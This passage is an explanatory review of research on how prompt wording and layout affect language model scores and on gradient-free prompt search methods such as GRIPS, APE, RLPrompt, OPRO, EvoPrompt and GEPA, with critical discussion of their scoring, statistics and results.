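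The study's synonyms also don't always preserve meaning. In one of Alkaeed's examples, the procedure replaces "auscultation" (listening to the sounds of the body) with "stethoscope", an instrument. A different answer after such an edit isn't necessarily a sign of sensitivity to wording.

### Rigid scoring as an explanation

Hua and colleagues blame much of the reported sensitivity on rigid scoring, which uses either answer matching, which looks for an expected form of answer, or likelihood scoring, which compares the probabilities of the options. Likelihood scoring can fail with one of their templates, which asks the model to reply "I have chosen option" followed by a letter. A model that follows this instruction would start with "I", so the probability of "B" as the first token is a poor guide to its answer.

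They also calculated the rank correlation between templates, which is 1 if two templates put the models in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. For four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average correlation rose from 0.30 with likelihood scoring to 0.92 when a language model judged whether each answer was correct. On GPQA, a harder science test, it rose from 0.15 to only 0.50. For mathematics problems, a scoring program that recognised equivalent formulas gave rankings as stable as the judge's, so automatic matching can work if it allows for different forms of the right answer.

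The objection applies to FormatSpread. Sclar and colleagues scored the Llama models by comparing the probabilities of the valid answers and GPT-3.5 by matching the start of its output. In their own results, a single change of layout shifted accuracy by at least 5 points in 24% of cases under matching, but in 11% under probability scoring.

Hua and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B Chat on paraphrased prompts. When they replaced rigid scoring with a judge, the standard deviation across prompts fell from 14.1 points to 1.8 and average accuracy rose from 37% to 56%. Many of the FormatSpread gaps would probably shrink too, but the study did not rerun those layouts, so by how much is unknown.

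The same problem may affect the delimiter study. Su and colleagues used likelihood scoring for the open models and answer matching for GPT-4o, after the standard program had failed to read GPT-4o's answers correctly. On ARC-Challenge, they found average scores of 44% for Llama 3.1 8B and 61% for Gemma 2 9B. Hua and colleagues, who used a judge, found averages of 83% and 90% for the same models. The studies used different prompts, but differences of 39 and 29 points suggest that the delimiter study often marked models wrong on questions they could answer.

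When people marked the answers, the sensitivity that remained depended on the test. In samples of 50 questions each, correctness varied between templates on 14% of the ARC-Challenge questions and 48% of the GPQA questions. The models always picked the most probable token, so random sampling doesn't explain these changes. But a small effect could produce the overall figure of 27% of questions. With 12 templates, only about one answer in 40 would need to change, if the changes were independent and spread evenly.

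This objection is also weaker against Eliav's results. A word limit is part of the request, so an answer that exceeds it has failed. The answers in the recall test were names and numbers, so a correct answer was less likely to be worded in an unexpected way.

### Whether stronger models are less sensitive

Larger models within a family haven't been reliably less sensitive to prompt changes. In the Llama 2 chat family, variation across prompts rose slightly with size. Su and colleagues' results are mixed, though they conclude that scale doesn't help. Llama 3.1 70B had a smaller spread than the 8B model on MMLU and ARC-Challenge but a larger one on CommonsenseQA. Eliav cites an earlier comparison by He and colleagues in which layout still affected GPT-4, but less than it affected GPT-3.5.

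Accuracy has little room to vary when it is close to 100%. In tests by Hua and colleagues on ARC-Challenge, GPT-4.1 Mini averaged 96.2% across templates with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, and Llama 3.1 8B averaged 82.8% with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. GPT-4.1 Mini's standard deviation was smaller in absolute terms but larger relative to its error rate, at about a tenth compared with a twentieth for Llama.

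The newest models in these comparisons, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, fit this pattern. Layout made little difference to their recall when Eliav's texts were short enough for nearly perfect scores, but the gaps between layouts grew as both models approached their limits. When no model could follow all 80 rules, every model had zero perfect answers, so the gap was also zero. A small spread on an easy or impossible test is therefore weak evidence that a model is insensitive to wording. The spread may shrink as models improve on a fixed test and reappear on a harder one.

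### A mathematical account of sensitivity

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, try to explain why prompts with the same meaning give different outputs. A model turns a prompt into a hidden state, a long list of numbers that each layer updates. Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the hidden states for two such prompts, and let $\pi(y \mid h)$ be the probability of the correct next token $y$. A first-order Taylor expansion estimates the difference in log probability from the gradient at $h_0$:

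$$\log \pi(y \mid h_1) - \log \pi(y \mid h_0) \approx \nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0)^\top (h_1 - h_0)$$

This is like estimating how far a hiker climbs from the slope of the hill and the length and direction of one step. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the size of the estimate:

$$\big|\nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0)^\top (h_1 - h_0)\big| \le \|\nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0)\| \cdot \|h_1 - h_0\|$$

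Liu and Chu measured the gradient and the distance between hidden states in small models with up to 4 billion parameters. In Llama 3.2 3B, the gradient shrank in later layers, but the distance grew from almost zero to about 70, and the product of the two rose. They conclude that language models push prompts with the same meaning apart, whereas an image classifier pulls pictures of the same kind of object together. The output probabilities for those prompts can therefore differ.

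The derivation assumes that the two hidden states are close, because the error in the estimate grows roughly with the square of the distance between them. Liu and Chu justify this assumption on the grounds that the prompts have similar meanings, but their measurements make it doubtful in later layers. If the states are not close, the product doesn't bound the true difference in log probability.

The comparison with image classifiers also has a problem. For the classifier, Liu and Chu scaled every vector to length 1, so no distance could exceed 2. A distance of 70 must come from unscaled vectors, and distances between those can grow because the vectors get longer, even if their directions stay close.

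A high upper bound also doesn't show that the outputs differ much. If the gradient has size 0.1 and the two hidden states are 70 apart, the bound is 7, which would allow the probability to change by a factor of about 1,100. But if the step from one hidden state to the other is at 89 degrees to the gradient, the estimated change is only 0.12, a factor of 1.13.

Two results support the account. The bound correlated strongly with an existing measure of prompt sensitivity, and forcing two prompts' hidden states to match at one layer made the outputs less sensitive. The second result is less informative than it seems, because matching the hidden states leaves later layers with less information to tell the prompts apart.

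Other experiments support a more modest claim, that information about layout persists deep into the model. Sclar and colleagues trained a classifier on the final hidden states of Llama 2 7B to identify which of ten layouts a prompt used, and it was at least 98% accurate. Su and colleagues studied a task in which Llama 3.1 8B had to look up an entry in a list. Their measure of attention to the correct entry was 25% higher when the examples were separated by newlines instead of spaces. This suggests more specifically that a good separator helps the model find the relevant part of the prompt.

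### Training models to ignore wording

Su and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on general instructions with randomly varied separators, which might keep a model from depending on one layout. They found no consistent benefit over ordinary fine-tuning. But the spread on MMLU was already only 1.2 points after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 2.2 points after fine-tuning with random separators. Without scores for the model before fine-tuning, it is unclear whether ordinary fine-tuning removed the sensitivity or there was little to begin with.

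Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, worked with bigger changes. They rewrote 11,842 multiple-choice questions as true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions, with three paraphrases of each type. A model solved a type if it answered at least two of the three paraphrases correctly, and other language models judged answers that a program couldn't mark reliably. Their measure of robustness is

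$$\text{robustness} = \frac{\text{share of questions solved in all four types}}{\text{share of questions solved in at least one type}}$$

Before training, GLM4-9B solved 12.08% of the questions in all four types. After training on all four, it solved 19.61%, and its robustness rose by 35%. Training on multiple-choice questions alone helped little and sometimes reduced robustness. Rewriting only about 30% of the training questions often produced most of the gain.

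These figures also imply that the share of questions solved in at least one type rose by about a fifth, so part of the improvement came from solving more questions. Perfect robustness isn't realistic here because the types differ in difficulty. A model that guesses on a true/false question is right half the time, but on an open question it has to produce the answer itself.

Sadrieh compared the gradients that different phrasings of the same task produce when a model trains on them together. For 57% of the trainable parameters, at least two phrasings gave gradients with opposite signs, and averaging the gradients cancelled about a fifth of their size.

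To reduce this conflict, Sadrieh developed two ways of combining the gradients. Prompt-TIES discards small updates, finds the direction that most of the remaining updates share, and averages only the updates in that direction. If three phrasings would change a parameter by +3, +2 and −1, a plain average gives +1.33, while averaging only the two positive updates gives +2.5. Prompt-DARE discards updates at random instead of by size and enlarges the rest to compensate.

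When training changed all the weights, these methods nearly halved the variation between phrasings on individual questions, with little loss of accuracy. Simply training on more phrasings produced the highest accuracy but didn't reliably reduce this variation. On average, 54% of the variation on individual questions came from the interaction between phrasing and question, meaning that a phrasing that helped with one question could hurt with another. This limits what a search can achieve when it must choose one prompt for all the questions.

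## How gradient-free prompt search works

Gradient-free search methods differ in how they make candidate prompts, score them and choose which to keep. Researchers developed the early methods on models that are now obsolete, but newer methods reuse many parts of the early ones.

### GRIPS: editing phrases

GRIPS, the method of Prasad and colleagues, starts from an instruction written for people. A parser, which is a program that works out the grammar of a sentence, splits the instruction into phrases. In each round, the search makes five candidates by applying one random edit to the current instruction. There are four kinds of edit:

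- Delete removes a phrase and stores it.
- Swap exchanges two phrases.
- Paraphrase replaces a phrase with a rewording from a small paraphrasing model.
- Add puts a deleted phrase back at a random place.

The search scores each candidate on 100 labelled examples. It uses balanced accuracy, which gives every answer class equal weight, and adds a bonus for varied answers:

$$\text{score} = \text{BalancedAccuracy} + 10H, \qquad H = -\sum_{y} p_y \ln p_y$$

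Here $p_y$ is the share of examples on which the model answers $y$. On a yes/no task, a model that gives each answer half the time gets a bonus of 6.9 points, and one that always answers "yes" gets none. The bonus helps separate candidates with similar accuracy. Without it, GPT-2 XL's average accuracy after the search was 1.5 points lower.

The best candidate replaces the current instruction only if it scores higher. The search ends after ten rounds, or sooner if the score stops improving, so it tests at most 50 candidates, which takes about 5,000 model calls. A slower variant, beam search, keeps several instructions at once and edits each of them.

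GRIPS raised average accuracy by 9.4 points on GPT-2 XL, 4.3 on InstructGPT babbage and 2.4 on the larger InstructGPT curie. Deletion was the most useful edit. GRIPS generates its edits at random, without using the model's mistakes to guide them. Only a paraphrase can add information that the original instruction lacked, and only by chance.

### APE: inferring the instruction from examples

*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) introduced Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), which uses a language model to write the candidate instructions. APE doesn't need a starting instruction. It gives this model a few inputs with their correct outputs and prompts it for an instruction that would produce those outputs. Given "hot → cold" and "tall → short", for example, the model might write "Write the opposite of the word."

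APE can prompt a model for the instruction in two ways. In forward mode, the model writes the instruction at the end of the text, after the examples. In reverse mode, a model trained to fill gaps writes it into a blank that can be anywhere in the text.

The score is either the share of correct answers or the log probability of the correct answers. To save model calls, APE first tests every candidate on a small random set of examples, drops the weak candidates and tests the rest on new examples. It can then ask the optimiser model for variants of the remaining candidates that have similar meanings. This resampling improved the average candidate but hardly changed the best score, so the standard version of APE leaves it out and runs a single round.

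With InstructGPT as the target model, APE's instructions did at least as well as human-written ones on all 24 language tasks in the main test. On every task, they also beat model-written instructions chosen without search, which suggests that testing several candidates helped. Many of the tasks follow a simple rule, such as picking out the second letter of a word. An instruction that states the rule gives the target model useful information, so APE's gains don't have to come from surface form.

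### RLPrompt: training a small model to write tokens

*RLPROMPT* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. Here, a small language model, distilGPT-2, chooses the prompt's tokens, and each action adds one token. Training changes only a small layer added to the model.

Once the prompt is complete, at two or five tokens in the classification experiments, the target model answers questions with it and the answers determine the reward. Training uses gradients through the small model but none through the target model, so the method counts as gradient-free. It does need the target model's token probabilities for classification, where the reward depends on the gap between the correct class $c$ and its strongest rival:

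$$\text{Gap}(c) = P(c) - \max_{c' \neq c} P(c')$$

The gap is positive when the answer is right. RLPrompt multiplies positive gaps by a large number, so getting one more example right increases the reward more than raising the model's confidence in an answer that is already right. This discourages prompts that push the model towards one class on every input.

RLPrompt can also rescale the rewards for each input, because some inputs are much harder than others. It subtracts the input's average reward and divides by the standard deviation. If three prompts earn 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on an easy input and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 on a hard one, both sets become 1.22, 0 and −1.22. The hard input then has as much influence on training as the easy one.

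RLPrompt stores what the search has learned in the added layer, whereas GRIPS keeps a current best prompt and edits it. After training, RLPrompt generates the final prompt by choosing the most probable token at each step. The reward doesn't depend on grammar, and the prompts are often gibberish. With RoBERTa-large as the target model, RLPrompt's five-token prompts were more accurate than those from GRIPS on every classification benchmark that both methods were tested on.

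### CLAPS: pruning the vocabulary first

RLPrompt can use any token in the target model's vocabulary. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Survival of the Most Influential Prompts*, showed that most of these tokens are not worth trying. They put each token $v$ before $N = 16$ training examples and measured how much it changed the average reward:

$$\Delta R(v) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[R(v, x_i) - R(x_i)\big]$$

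The reward $R$ is the log probability of the correct answer. On an inference task with the base version of Flan-T5, about 1% of tokens had a disproportionate effect. Most of the others made almost no difference or did harm.

Their method, CLAPS, uses this measure to shrink the vocabulary before the search:

1. Group tokens with similar vectors and keep 2,000 representatives. This step is optional.
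2. Measure the influence of each remaining token and keep the best 200.
3. Search for prompts made only of those 200 tokens.

Even 200 tokens can form about 3.2 × 10¹¹ five-token prompts, so the last step still needs a search method. One option is evolutionary search, which keeps the best tenth of prompts in each round. It makes half of the next generation by exchanging tokens between two survivors, and the other half by randomly replacing tokens in one survivor. A simpler option, greedy search, picks the best token for each position in turn, so it tests only 1,000 candidates for a five-token prompt.

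CLAPS outperformed RLPrompt while using 2.8% of its running time. On the inference task, the median accuracy of 100 random prompts from the pruned vocabulary was about the same as the accuracy of RLPrompt's final prompt. Much of CLAPS's accuracy on this task therefore came from choosing the right tokens, before the search for a good combination began.

### OPRO: showing the optimiser model past scores

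Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, returned to whole sentences. Their method, Optimization by PROmpting (OPRO), gives the optimiser model a record of the search so far. This text, called the meta-prompt, has three parts:

- the 20 best instructions found so far with their scores, from lowest to highest
- three example questions with answers, marked to show where the instruction will go
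- a request for a new instruction that differs from the old ones and scores as high as possible

The optimiser model answers the meta-prompt eight times, which gives up to eight new instructions. The target model uses each one to answer a fixed set of training questions, and the 20 best instructions found so far go into the next meta-prompt. For GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, the fixed set had about 260 questions. A full run of 200 rounds could produce 1,600 instructions and need more than 400,000 answers from the target model.

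Listing the instructions from lowest to highest score worked better than the reverse order or a random one. Yang and colleagues suggest that the optimiser model may be more influenced by text near the end of its prompt.

One target model was PaLM 2-L, a Google model without instruction training, which received the instruction as the opening words of its answer. "Let's think step by step", a human-written prompt, gave 71.8% accuracy on the GSM8K test. OPRO found "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", which gave 80.2%. Yang and colleagues chose which instruction to report by its test accuracy, which inflates the result somewhat. But with 1,319 test questions, chance is unlikely to explain most of the 8-point gain. On a second target model, text-bison, the best instruction scored 68.5%, compared with 64.4% for "Let's think step by step" and 65.6% for a prompt that APE had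 found.

PaLM 2-L was also very sensitive to wording. "Let's solve the problem together" scored 60.5%. "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step" combines that sentence with the successful step-by-step prompt, but it scored only 49.4%. A single new instruction can therefore be misleadingly bad, so OPRO generates several in each round.

OPRO also depends on a capable optimiser model. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) tests the method with Llama 2 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and Gemini Pro, and argues that small models are limited as optimisers. More recent experiments often use leading models as the optimiser. *RLPE* (2026), for example, uses GPT-5.6 Sol for this role in two existing search methods.

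### EvoPrompt: crossover and mutation

*EvoPrompt* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) combined a language model with evolutionary algorithms, which maintain a population of solutions, combine and alter them, and keep the best. The starting population includes both human-written and model-written prompts.

In the genetic version, the search picks two parents at random, with probabilities in proportion to their scores:

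$$P(i) = \frac{s_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} s_j}$$

If three prompts score 80, 70 and 50, their chances of selection are 40%, 35% and 25%, so weaker prompts still become parents fairly often. The optimiser model combines two parents into one prompt (crossover) and then changes part of the result (mutation). After creating $N$ new prompts, the search keeps the best $N$ from the old and new prompts combined.

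Guo and colleagues also adapted differential evolution, which normally works on lists of numbers. It takes three solutions $a$, $b$ and $c$ and forms a new one:

$$y = a + F(b - c)$$

where $F$ sets the size of the change. Prompts can't be subtracted, so the optimiser model finds the parts in which two prompts differ and rewrites only those. It inserts the rewritten parts into the best prompt so far and mixes the result with another prompt from the population. The new prompt replaces that one only if it scores higher. The reasoning is that parts shared by two surviving prompts are probably useful and should stay.

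On seven classification tasks with Alpaca 7B, a small open model, human-written instructions averaged 71.1% accuracy and APE's averaged 73.8%. The genetic algorithm version of EvoPrompt averaged 76.3%, and the differential evolution version averaged 77.1%.

### GEPA: rewriting prompts from written feedback

OPRO shows the optimiser model each prompt's score, but not why the prompt failed. ProTeGi had already used written comments on errors to revise prompts. GEPA, by Agrawal and colleagues, combined such comments with a population of prompts and a new rule for choosing which prompt to revise.

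GEPA can optimise systems with several prompts, called modules. A system that answers questions from documents might use one prompt to write a search query, another to summarise what it finds and a third to write the answer. The loop works as follows:

1. Split the training tasks into a feedback set and a validation set, and score the starting system on every validation task.
2. Choose a candidate system from the pool, using the rule described below.
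3. Choose one of its modules to rewrite, taking the modules in turn.
4. Run the candidate on a minibatch, which is a small random sample from the feedback set. Record its outputs, reasoning, scores and any written feedback.
5. Give the optimiser model the module's current prompt and these records. Ask it to work out what went wrong or right and to write a better prompt.
6. Run the system with the new prompt on the same minibatch. If the average score is no higher, discard the new version. If it is higher, add the version to the pool and score it on every validation task.
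7. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out, then choose the candidate with the highest average validation score.

The feedback can be a compiler's error message, a list of failed requirements or an explanation from a human grader. It often helps the optimiser model add information missing from the old prompt. In one of the document systems, the prompt for writing a second search query began as one line naming the inputs and the output. The final version told the model to look for what the first search had missed. For example, if the first document gave the population of a small parish but the question was about the wider region, the new query should name the region.

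The minibatch filters prompts using few rollouts, but validation still takes up most of the rollout budget. Counting only rollouts on the feedback set, GEPA needed 79 to 737 to reach its best prompts.

### Choosing which prompt to rewrite

A greedy search always rewrites the candidate with the highest average score. GEPA also keeps candidates that do best on particular tasks. Suppose the pool contains three candidates with these scores:

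| Candidate | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

For each task, GEPA lists the candidates with the top score. These are A and C on task 1, A on task 2, and B on task 3. It then removes any candidate that another one dominates, meaning the other scores at least as high on every task and higher on at least one. A dominates C, so GEPA removes C. A now leads on two tasks and B on one, so GEPA draws A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3, whereas a greedy search would always choose A.

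B may be worth rewriting because its prompt may contain something that helps with task 3. The non-dominated candidates form a Pareto front, hence the "Pareto" in the method's name, Genetic-Pareto. The rule can waste rewrites because a model's answers vary by chance. If B solved task 3 only by luck, a third of the rewrites would still start from B until another candidate solved that task. The damage is limited because GEPA chooses its final prompt by average score.

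Agrawal and colleagues compared selection rules on Qwen3 8B while keeping the rest of the method the same. Their beam search kept the four candidates with the highest average scores.

| Selection rule | HotpotQA | IFBench | HoVer | PUPA | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 42.33 | 36.90 | 35.33 | 80.82 | – |
| Greedy | 58.33 | 30.44 | 45.33 | 85.45 | +6.05 |
| Beam search | 57.33 | 36.39 | 41.00 | 81.08 | +5.11 |
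| GEPA | 62.33 | 38.61 | 52.33 | 91.85 | +12.44 |

HotpotQA contains questions that require several documents, IFBench tests whether a model follows exact requirements, HoVer involves checking claims against documents, and PUPA tests whether a system can use an outside model without revealing private information. GEPA's rule did best on all four. Beam search did slightly worse than greedy search, so keeping more candidates was not enough on its own. The candidates with the highest average scores may be too similar to produce new ideas. On IFBench, both beam search and greedy search ended with lower scores than the starting prompt.

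### GEPA's results

The main comparison used GPT-4.1 Mini and MIPROv2, an earlier method that chooses instructions and solved examples together.

| Benchmark | Starting prompt | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 38.00 | 58.00 | 69.00 |
| IFBench | 47.79 | 49.15 | 52.72 |
| HoVer | 46.33 | 48.33 | 51.67 |
| PUPA | 78.57 | 83.37 | 94.47 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 49.33 | 51.33 | 59.33 |
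| LiveBench-Math | 58.20 | 61.84 | 64.13 |
| Average | 53.03 | 58.67 | 65.22 |

GEPA gained 12.19 points on average, compared with 5.64 for MIPROv2. More than 40% of GEPA's total gain came from HotpotQA. On the other five benchmarks, GEPA gained 8.4 points on average and MIPROv2 gained 2.8, so GEPA's advantage doesn't depend on HotpotQA. But some of the starting instructions were very brief, such as the one-line prompt for the second search query, so a team that had already written careful instructions would probably see smaller gains. The AIME test has only 30 problems, so a 10-point gain there is three problems.

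GEPA's prompts were also up to 9.2 times shorter than MIPROv2's, because MIPROv2's prompts include solved examples, which are long. Shorter prompts are cheaper to run, since providers charge for input tokens.

GEPA raised Qwen3 8B's average score by 9.62 points, and MIPROv2 raised it by 2.61. Agrawal and colleagues also trained the model's weights with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, for 24,000 rollouts. GRPO raised the average by 3.68 points, but it scored higher than GEPA on AIME (38% compared with 32%). A variant of GEPA that merges modules from different candidates raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by another point but lowered Qwen3 8B's.

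Later studies got noticeably different scores with GEPA. *FAPO* (2026), which introduces a rival optimiser, reran GEPA with Claude Opus 4.6 as the optimiser model and got results ranging from 3.78 points lower to 7.97 points higher than the published ones. In *ROMA* (2026), GPT-4.1 Mini scored 30% on AIME 2025 after GEPA optimisation, about half the score that Agrawal and colleagues report. The set-ups may have differed in ways that matter, such as the system around the model. Comparing optimisers within one study is therefore more informative than comparing scores from different studies.

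### Whether search still helps stronger models

Stronger models might need less help from a prompt. GRIPS gave smaller gains on stronger models in 2022, and *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Black-Box Prompt Optimization as the Scale of LLMs* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern on newer ones. The paper tested EvoPrompt, ProTeGi and BPO on DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The tasks were sorting film reviews by sentiment and news by topic, summarising conversations and simplifying sentences.

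The average relative improvements on the two sorting tasks were 0.86% for DeepSeek V3 and 1.16% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On the two writing tasks they were 1.04% and 2.03%. With EvoPrompt, the relative gain on film reviews fell from 12% for Qwen 2.5 7B to 5.9% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 1.1% for DeepSeek V3. DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 56.0% to 56.6%, a difference of three of the 500 test questions, which could easily be chance.

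Differences other than size could also explain the result, since DeepSeek V3 belongs to a different family from the Qwen models and was trained differently. The tasks also left little for a prompt to clarify, because the starting prompt for the news task already listed the four topics. The optimised version for DeepSeek V3 mostly replaced words with synonyms, such as "main topic" for "category". These results are good evidence that rewording a clear, simple instruction does little for a large model, but weaker evidence about searches that add missing information. The study didn't test reasoning models.

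Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, offer an explanation that doesn't depend on size. They point out that a search can work only if the real differences between prompts are large enough to see through the random variation in a model's answers. Suppose $N$ prompts have true success rates $p_1, \dots, p_N$ on one question, with average $\bar{p}$, and the search samples $M$ answers for each prompt. The expected variance of the measured scores is the sum of two parts, one from random variation in the answers and one from real differences between the prompts:

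$$V_{\text{answers}} = \frac{N-1}{NM}\;\overline{p(1-p)} \qquad\qquad V_{\text{prompts}} = \overline{(p-\bar{p})^2}$$

A bar means the average over the $N$ prompts.

If half of 16 prompts have a true success rate of 40% and half have 60%, the real differences contribute 0.01 to the variance in measured success rates. With two answers per prompt, random variation contributes about 0.11, so the ranking is mostly noise. With 128 answers per prompt, random variation contributes only about 0.002, and the better prompts are easy to identify.

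Gao and colleagues updated the idea behind RLPrompt by training a small Qwen3 model to write system prompts for a fixed copy of itself. Both this search and GEPA improved results on IFBench but not on AIME. A good system prompt tends to help with many IFBench questions, but on AIME the real differences between prompts were smaller than the random variation.

Adding more training questions can make this worse. If one prompt helps on the first question and hurts on the second, and another does the opposite, their average scores are the same and the search can't choose between them. Sadrieh's results on phrasings point to the same problem. Gao and colleagues therefore trained only on the two AIME 2024 problems where candidate prompts' scores differed most. The resulting system prompt also improved performance on other reasoning benchmarks.

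Other evaluations from 2026 also give mixed results:

- Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026), in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, used GPT-4o-mini as both target model and optimiser model. Across six tasks, the optimised prompts averaged 74.0% to 74.3%, compared with 74.5% for the plain instructions. The search ran for only three rounds.
- In *Beyond the Answer* (2026), GEPA raised DeepSeek-V3.2 from 91.7% to 100% on algebra and GPT-5.4-mini from 50% to 61.1%, but left Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 50%. A hand-written prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning did better than GEPA's final prompt on Claude. All the scores are multiples of 1/36, which suggests a test of 36 questions, so DeepSeek's gain was probably three questions.
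- *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps on Locally Served Reasoning* (2026) reports that GEPA raised a DeepSeek reasoning model from 85.2% to 90.8% on 500 mathematics problems, a statistically significant gain. A hand-written prompt gained only 2 points, which was not significant.

The DeepSeek result also shows that part of a gain can come from formatting. GEPA's prompt included instructions to give exact values instead of decimals and to write multiple-choice answers in a particular form, so some answers that had nearly matched the expected ones now matched. As with the rigid scoring that Hua and colleagues criticised, this part of the gain doesn't mean that the model has become better at mathematics.

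Lesort and colleagues found that no optimiser raised GPT-5.6 Luna's average score on the chess benchmark, while Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite improved a lot. This matches the idea that some models have more to gain from optimisation. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) finds larger benefits on complex and open-ended tasks, and shows that optimising the prompt for each model can change which model ranks first.

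Large gains from prompt search don't necessarily bring a weak model level with a strong one. *HALLMARK* (2026) used GEPA to improve Claude Haiku 4.5's prompt for spotting invented citations. Claude Opus 4.7 with the standard prompt still caught far more invented citations at a similar rate of false alarms.

These results suggest that whether search helps depends less on model size than on whether the prompt lacks something the model needs. Search is most likely to help if the starting instructions lack detail, the task has unstated rules or the required format is unusual. It's less likely to help when the instruction is already clear and errors come from the difficulty of the problem. Most of the models named in these evaluations are small or mid-sized, so there is still little evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

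### Why optimiser models produce fluent prompts

RLPrompt and GEPA both search for prompts that score well, but RLPrompt often returns gibberish and GEPA returns readable instructions. The difference comes mainly from how they generate candidates. GEPA asks a language model to write instructions, and the model nearly always writes ordinary prose, so the search rarely has gibberish to choose from.

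Suppose an optimiser model gives each token of a five-token jumble a probability of 1 in 50,000. The whole jumble then has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻²⁴, so the 1,600 attempts in a full OPRO run would almost certainly not produce it, even if it were the best prompt. CLAPS combines tokens without regard for grammar, so it can find such strings easily.

Guo and colleagues chose a language model for EvoPrompt partly because standard evolutionary algorithms change each part of a solution independently, which would soon make a sentence unreadable. A language model can combine two prompts into a coherent new one. Researchers can narrow the search further, for example by asking the optimiser model for short, widely applicable instructions.

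The choice of optimiser model also affects style. Yang and colleagues used four optimiser models with PaLM 2-L as the target and reported the best GSM8K prompt from each:

| Optimiser model | Style of best prompt | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-L, instruction-tuned | One short sentence asking for steps | 80.2% |
| PaLM 2-L | Three words: "Break this down." | 79.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | A longer sentence about arithmetic and logic | 78.5% |
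| GPT-4 | A longer sentence about numerical skill and clear thinking | 74.5% |

The target model and the test were the same throughout, so the differences in style came from the optimiser models. GPT-4, the most capable of them, found the weakest of the four prompts. A stronger optimiser model therefore doesn't guarantee a better result, though the optimiser's strength may matter more in a method like GEPA, where the model has to diagnose errors.

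A search can avoid depending on a single model's style by using several optimiser models. *ROMA* describes a version of GEPA that collects proposals from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, then uses other model calls to judge and merge them. With GPT-4.1 Mini as the main target model, this version beat ordinary GEPA by 2.3 points on AIME, 3 on HotpotQA and 6.1 on the privacy task. But all three optimisers write fluent English, so the wider choice of proposals doesn't make unreadable prompts any more likely.

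A readable prompt can therefore mislead people about why it works. PaLM 2-L did well with a prompt containing "Take a deep breath", but it did almost as well with "Break this down", which lacks that phrase. The phrase may have helped, or it may just be the kind of thing an optimiser model writes. Longer prompts make the problem worse. In *Beyond the Answer*, GEPA's final prompts were often about twice as long as its starting prompts. Because the search scores each prompt as a whole, it can keep a useless sentence as long as the rest of the prompt helps.

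## Readable prompts with irrelevant content: real effects and chance

Prompt searches sometimes return readable instructions that have little to do with the task. The odd content may improve the model's answers, but the prompt may also have scored best by chance or because of something else in it.

### "Positive thinking" and Star Trek

Battle and Gollapudi (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts*, tested whether encouragement helps a model solve GSM8K's school mathematics problems. They built system messages from an opener such as "You are an expert mathematician", a task description, and a closer such as "This will be fun!" There were five openers, three descriptions and four closers, counting an empty option for each, which gave 60 combinations. The baseline was the combination with all three parts empty, meaning no system message.

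They ran every combination with and without step-by-step reasoning on the first 10, 25, 50 and 100 questions of the test set. The prompt always included four solved examples, and only the exact number counted as correct. These are the results for 100 questions with step-by-step reasoning:

| Model | No system message | Average of all 60 | Worst | Best | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
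| Mistral 7B | 35% | 40.3% | 35% | 44% | 1.8 points |
| Llama 2 13B | 47% | 45.4% | 41% | 49% | 1.6 points |
| Llama 2 70B | 63% | 66.2% | 62% | 70% | 1.8 points |

Mistral did better with almost any system message than with none. Its baseline was 2.9 standard deviations below the average, which is unlikely to be luck because the researchers had chosen the baseline in advance. But many combinations also contained a plain request to solve the problem, so encouragement may not be what raised the scores. On Llama 2 13B, however, the baseline beat the average, and on Llama 2 70B without step-by-step reasoning, the empty message scored at least as well as any other. Battle and Gollapudi suggest that there may be no real trend.

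They then had each model optimise its own system message, together with the opening words of its answer, using a software library called DSPy. The optimisation questions came from the end of the test set and did not overlap with the evaluation questions. Some of the winning messages were very strange:

- Llama 2 70B, with 50 questions, produced an order to plot a course through turbulence and find the source of an anomaly. The answer was to begin as a captain's log, in the style of Star Trek.
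- With 100 questions, the same model produced a message in which the life of a president's adviser depends on the solution.
- Llama 2 13B, with 100 questions, produced a request to solve 2x + 3 = 7.
- Mistral, with 100 questions, produced an instruction to say whether the sum of two numbers is even or odd.

Battle and Gollapudi's scores don't support their suggestion that an affinity for Star Trek can improve the model's mathematical reasoning. With the Star Trek prompt, the model scored 66% on the 50 questions used to optimise the prompt but 52% on the 50 evaluation questions. With no system message, it scored 60% on the evaluation questions.

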